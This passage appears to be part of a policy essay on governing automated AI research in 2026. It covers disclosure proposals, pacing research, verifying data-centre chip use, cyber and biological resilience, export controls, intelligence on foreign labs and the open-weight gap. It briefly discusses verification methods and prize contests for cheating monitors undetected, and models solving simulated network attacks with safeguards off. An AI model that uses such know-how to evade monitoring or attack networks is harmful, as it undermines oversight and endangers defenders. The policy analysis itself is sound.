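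In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues also call for mandatory reporting on the extent of automation, the pace of progress, the division of research spending, and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. They would also place auditors inside companies, which would make it harder to choose a flattering definition or leave out an awkward result.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its own guide in late November. *Technical primer* describes what developers could do about automated research and what evidence would help governments and the public follow it. Like Toner and colleagues, AISI is concerned about losing both time and oversight. On this reasoning, a government needs to know both how fast capabilities are improving and how much of the development process AI controls, because either could change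 a great deal without the other.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to develop best practice with industry, which could later become formal standards. This may keep informal channels open, but it leaves the timing largely to companies.

| Proposal | Should companies have to report automation indicators? | Who would examine the evidence |
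|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues | Left open | Government, the public or both |
| IFP | No, but they should publish them voluntarily | Outside experts, and CAISI staff placed in companies |
| OpenAI | Yes, in public | The public |
| Chan and colleagues | Yes | Auditors placed in companies |
| AISI | Not seeking a mandate | AISI, industry and other governments |

Whichever approach a government chose, it would need people who can understand the reports. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and previously proposed a staff of 184. It also wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Evidence of a sudden acceleration would be of little use if it took three months to reach anyone with the power to act.

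### Slowing some research and checking that others do too

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP found the request too vague and proposed that governments and companies agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer.

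When a company restricts one model, its chips can shift to others, as happened at OpenAI in August. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. During the following week, in one group of training workloads, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the group's total computing power fell by only about 2%.

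The restriction therefore worked on its target but barely reduced this kind of training overall. A policy that limited only the riskiest model could have the same result, because companies could use the freed chips to improve a slightly weaker one. IFP's plan to direct the chips to safety research or serving customers addresses this problem, but someone would have to check that companies complied.

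Chan and colleagues suggest stronger measures, including a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, research in computing environments cut off from other networks, and the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments. A speed limit would address the loss of time directly. Enforcing it would require measuring capability accurately enough, and METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

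An international agreement would be harder still, because each side would want proof that the other was keeping to it. IFP describes several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips:

- **Metering** records signals such as power use, from which inspectors can infer what type of work is running.
- **Chip mechanisms** let the hardware confirm certain facts about its use without revealing the underlying data.
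- **Spot checks** rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the operator declared.
- **AI inspectors** examine sensitive information, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

None of these methods is mature, and IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem. It recommends test facilities, research funding and competitions in which teams win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. Inspectors cannot attach a meter, even a perfect one, to a data centre they don't know about.

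### Resilience to attacks and other shocks

Toner and colleagues also recommend preparing society for highly advanced AI in general. They call such measures low-regret because better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful even if AI research never became fully automated. They suggest making emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI capabilities and preparing for upheaval in the labour market.

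The case for better cyber defences became much stronger in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers might not have been able to do the same.

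Real defenders were under pressure too. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities. He sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but he expects the number of vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

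IFP proposes using AI to repair widely used open-source software before attackers find the faults. It also proposes translating old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. The main difficulty is how quickly AI's cyber capabilities are growing. IFP estimates that they double about every five months, or more than fivefold in a year. A three-year programme to secure today's software would face much more capable attackers by the time it finished.

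Biological defences are harder to speed up. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI may be able to supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment in buildings. IFP acknowledges that the measured benefit of AI to novices was not significant as of mid-2025, but it recommends acting early because the defences take long to build. Its proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators, and spending $80 million a year on a system to detect new pathogens in travellers, wastewater and clinics.

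The objection to resilience is that governments could spend almost any amount on it without reaching a clear point at which society is ready. The term "low-regret" also fits some measures better than others. Repairing software that hospitals already use is valuable in nearly every future, whereas retraining workers for jobs that AI might soon do could waste money and time.

### Controls on computing power

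Automating AI research would make chips more valuable. If AI does the research, an organisation with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, or run them faster. Toner and colleagues point out that more efficient models would not remove this advantage, because the organisation with more chips could also run more copies of those models. Limiting a rival country's access to chips could therefore slow its automated research, and they note that the United States and its allies could do this with export controls.

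IFP estimates that such controls give the United States about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and a lead of about eight months in model capabilities. It thinks tighter rules could raise the advantage in computing power to well over 100 times. A rough calculation shows what that might be worth. If better methods make training more efficient at a steady rate, a country with fewer chips has to wait for the methods to make up the difference:

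lead in months ≈ 8 × log₁₀(advantage in computing power)

The lead is eight months with a tenfold advantage, as IFP estimates, and 16 months with a hundredfold advantage. IFP cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven months. That would bring the total to about 23 months, close to IFP's best case of more than two years.

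Existing controls on AI chips have important gaps. The United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, according to IFP, but approved sales, smuggling, manufacturing through third countries and cloud services reduce their advantage in access to about tenfold. Stopping chips at the border doesn't prevent a company from renting them abroad. The White House has said that Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best Chinese model at the time, was trained through the cloud on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

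The formula also assumes steady progress, which automation might disrupt. If research went twice as fast and the new methods spread quickly, the hundredfold advantage would give a lead of eight months instead of 16. If the leading companies kept their methods secret, the lead could grow. Chip controls are therefore much more valuable with good security. IFP writes that companies cannot currently prevent well-resourced states from stealing model weights, and a single theft could erase most of the lead.

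A longer lead also helps manage risks only if someone uses it to do so. IFP argues that it would let American companies move computing power to safety research without falling behind. But export controls don't require them to do this, and American companies also compete with one another. China might also be less willing to accept limits on automated research if it thought those limits would make its disadvantage permanent. IFP replies that a larger lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. That is possible, but more leverage wouldn't necessarily create trust.

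### Intelligence on foreign companies

Disclosure laws do not apply to companies outside a government's jurisdiction. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest that the United States and its allies consider using intelligence agencies to learn about automated research at these companies, especially if the companies do not share information voluntarily. Otherwise, a government might slow its own companies without knowing whether rivals were doing the same, or start a race against a rival that had made little progress.

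IFP proposes giving the American agencies a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology. It also wants the agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales to find large data centres. The search for data centres is the most promising part of the plan, because a large one uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat. It could also fill the gap that metering leaves in an international agreement.

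Discovering what happens inside is much harder, because a chatbot service and an automated research laboratory could occupy identical buildings. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages or recruit staff, but they may learn little from fragments of a company's data, since even Anthropic was late to recognise its own acceleration. They could also mistake an ordinary new model for a sign of acceleration.

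Spying could also harm attempts at cooperation. IFP recommends that the United States and China discuss shared guidelines and verification methods at the dialogue on AI risks planned for September 2026. If China discovered expanded US spying on its AI companies, it might treat proposed inspections as another way to collect secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while spying on each other, which offers some reassurance, but counting missiles reveals less commercially valuable information than inspecting an AI company's research.

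### The open-weight gap

Some policies assume that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, will never be far behind the best closed ones. An official might see little point in restricting a closed model if an open one will soon match it. Outside researchers may also hope to learn about frontier systems by studying open models that are nearly as capable. Toner and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated in secret, open models would fall further behind, which could undermine such policies.

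Measurements from 2026 do not yet show this happening. In July, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models, according to AISI's summary of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes published the same month. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts a later open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

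The newest result supports a similar figure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights became public in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. In August, IFP predicted that Chinese organisations would be able to make wide use of a model with Mythos's capabilities by the end of 2026. That forecast was about right, at least for hacking.

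A gap that stays steady in months can still grow in capability, as with the lead of internal models over released ones. At the rates of improvement that METR found at Anthropic, an eight-month gap in 2025 would have equaled about 10 index points, while a gap of five and a half months in 2026 would equal about 13. This comparison is rough because the months come from cyber tests and the points from one company's general index.

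These estimates also compare open models with closed models that companies have released or given to testers. If a company's best internal model were three months ahead of those, a gap of four to seven months would become seven to ten. The open-weight gap is therefore a poor measure of how far research has advanced inside the companies.

The lag between open models and the leading closed ones is a useful measure of how long defenders have to prepare. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. If open models remain four to seven months behind, one of them could match GPT-6 Astra's performance on AISI's harder simulation in the first half of 2027. Governments and companies have until then to fix the weaknesses Astra can already exploit.
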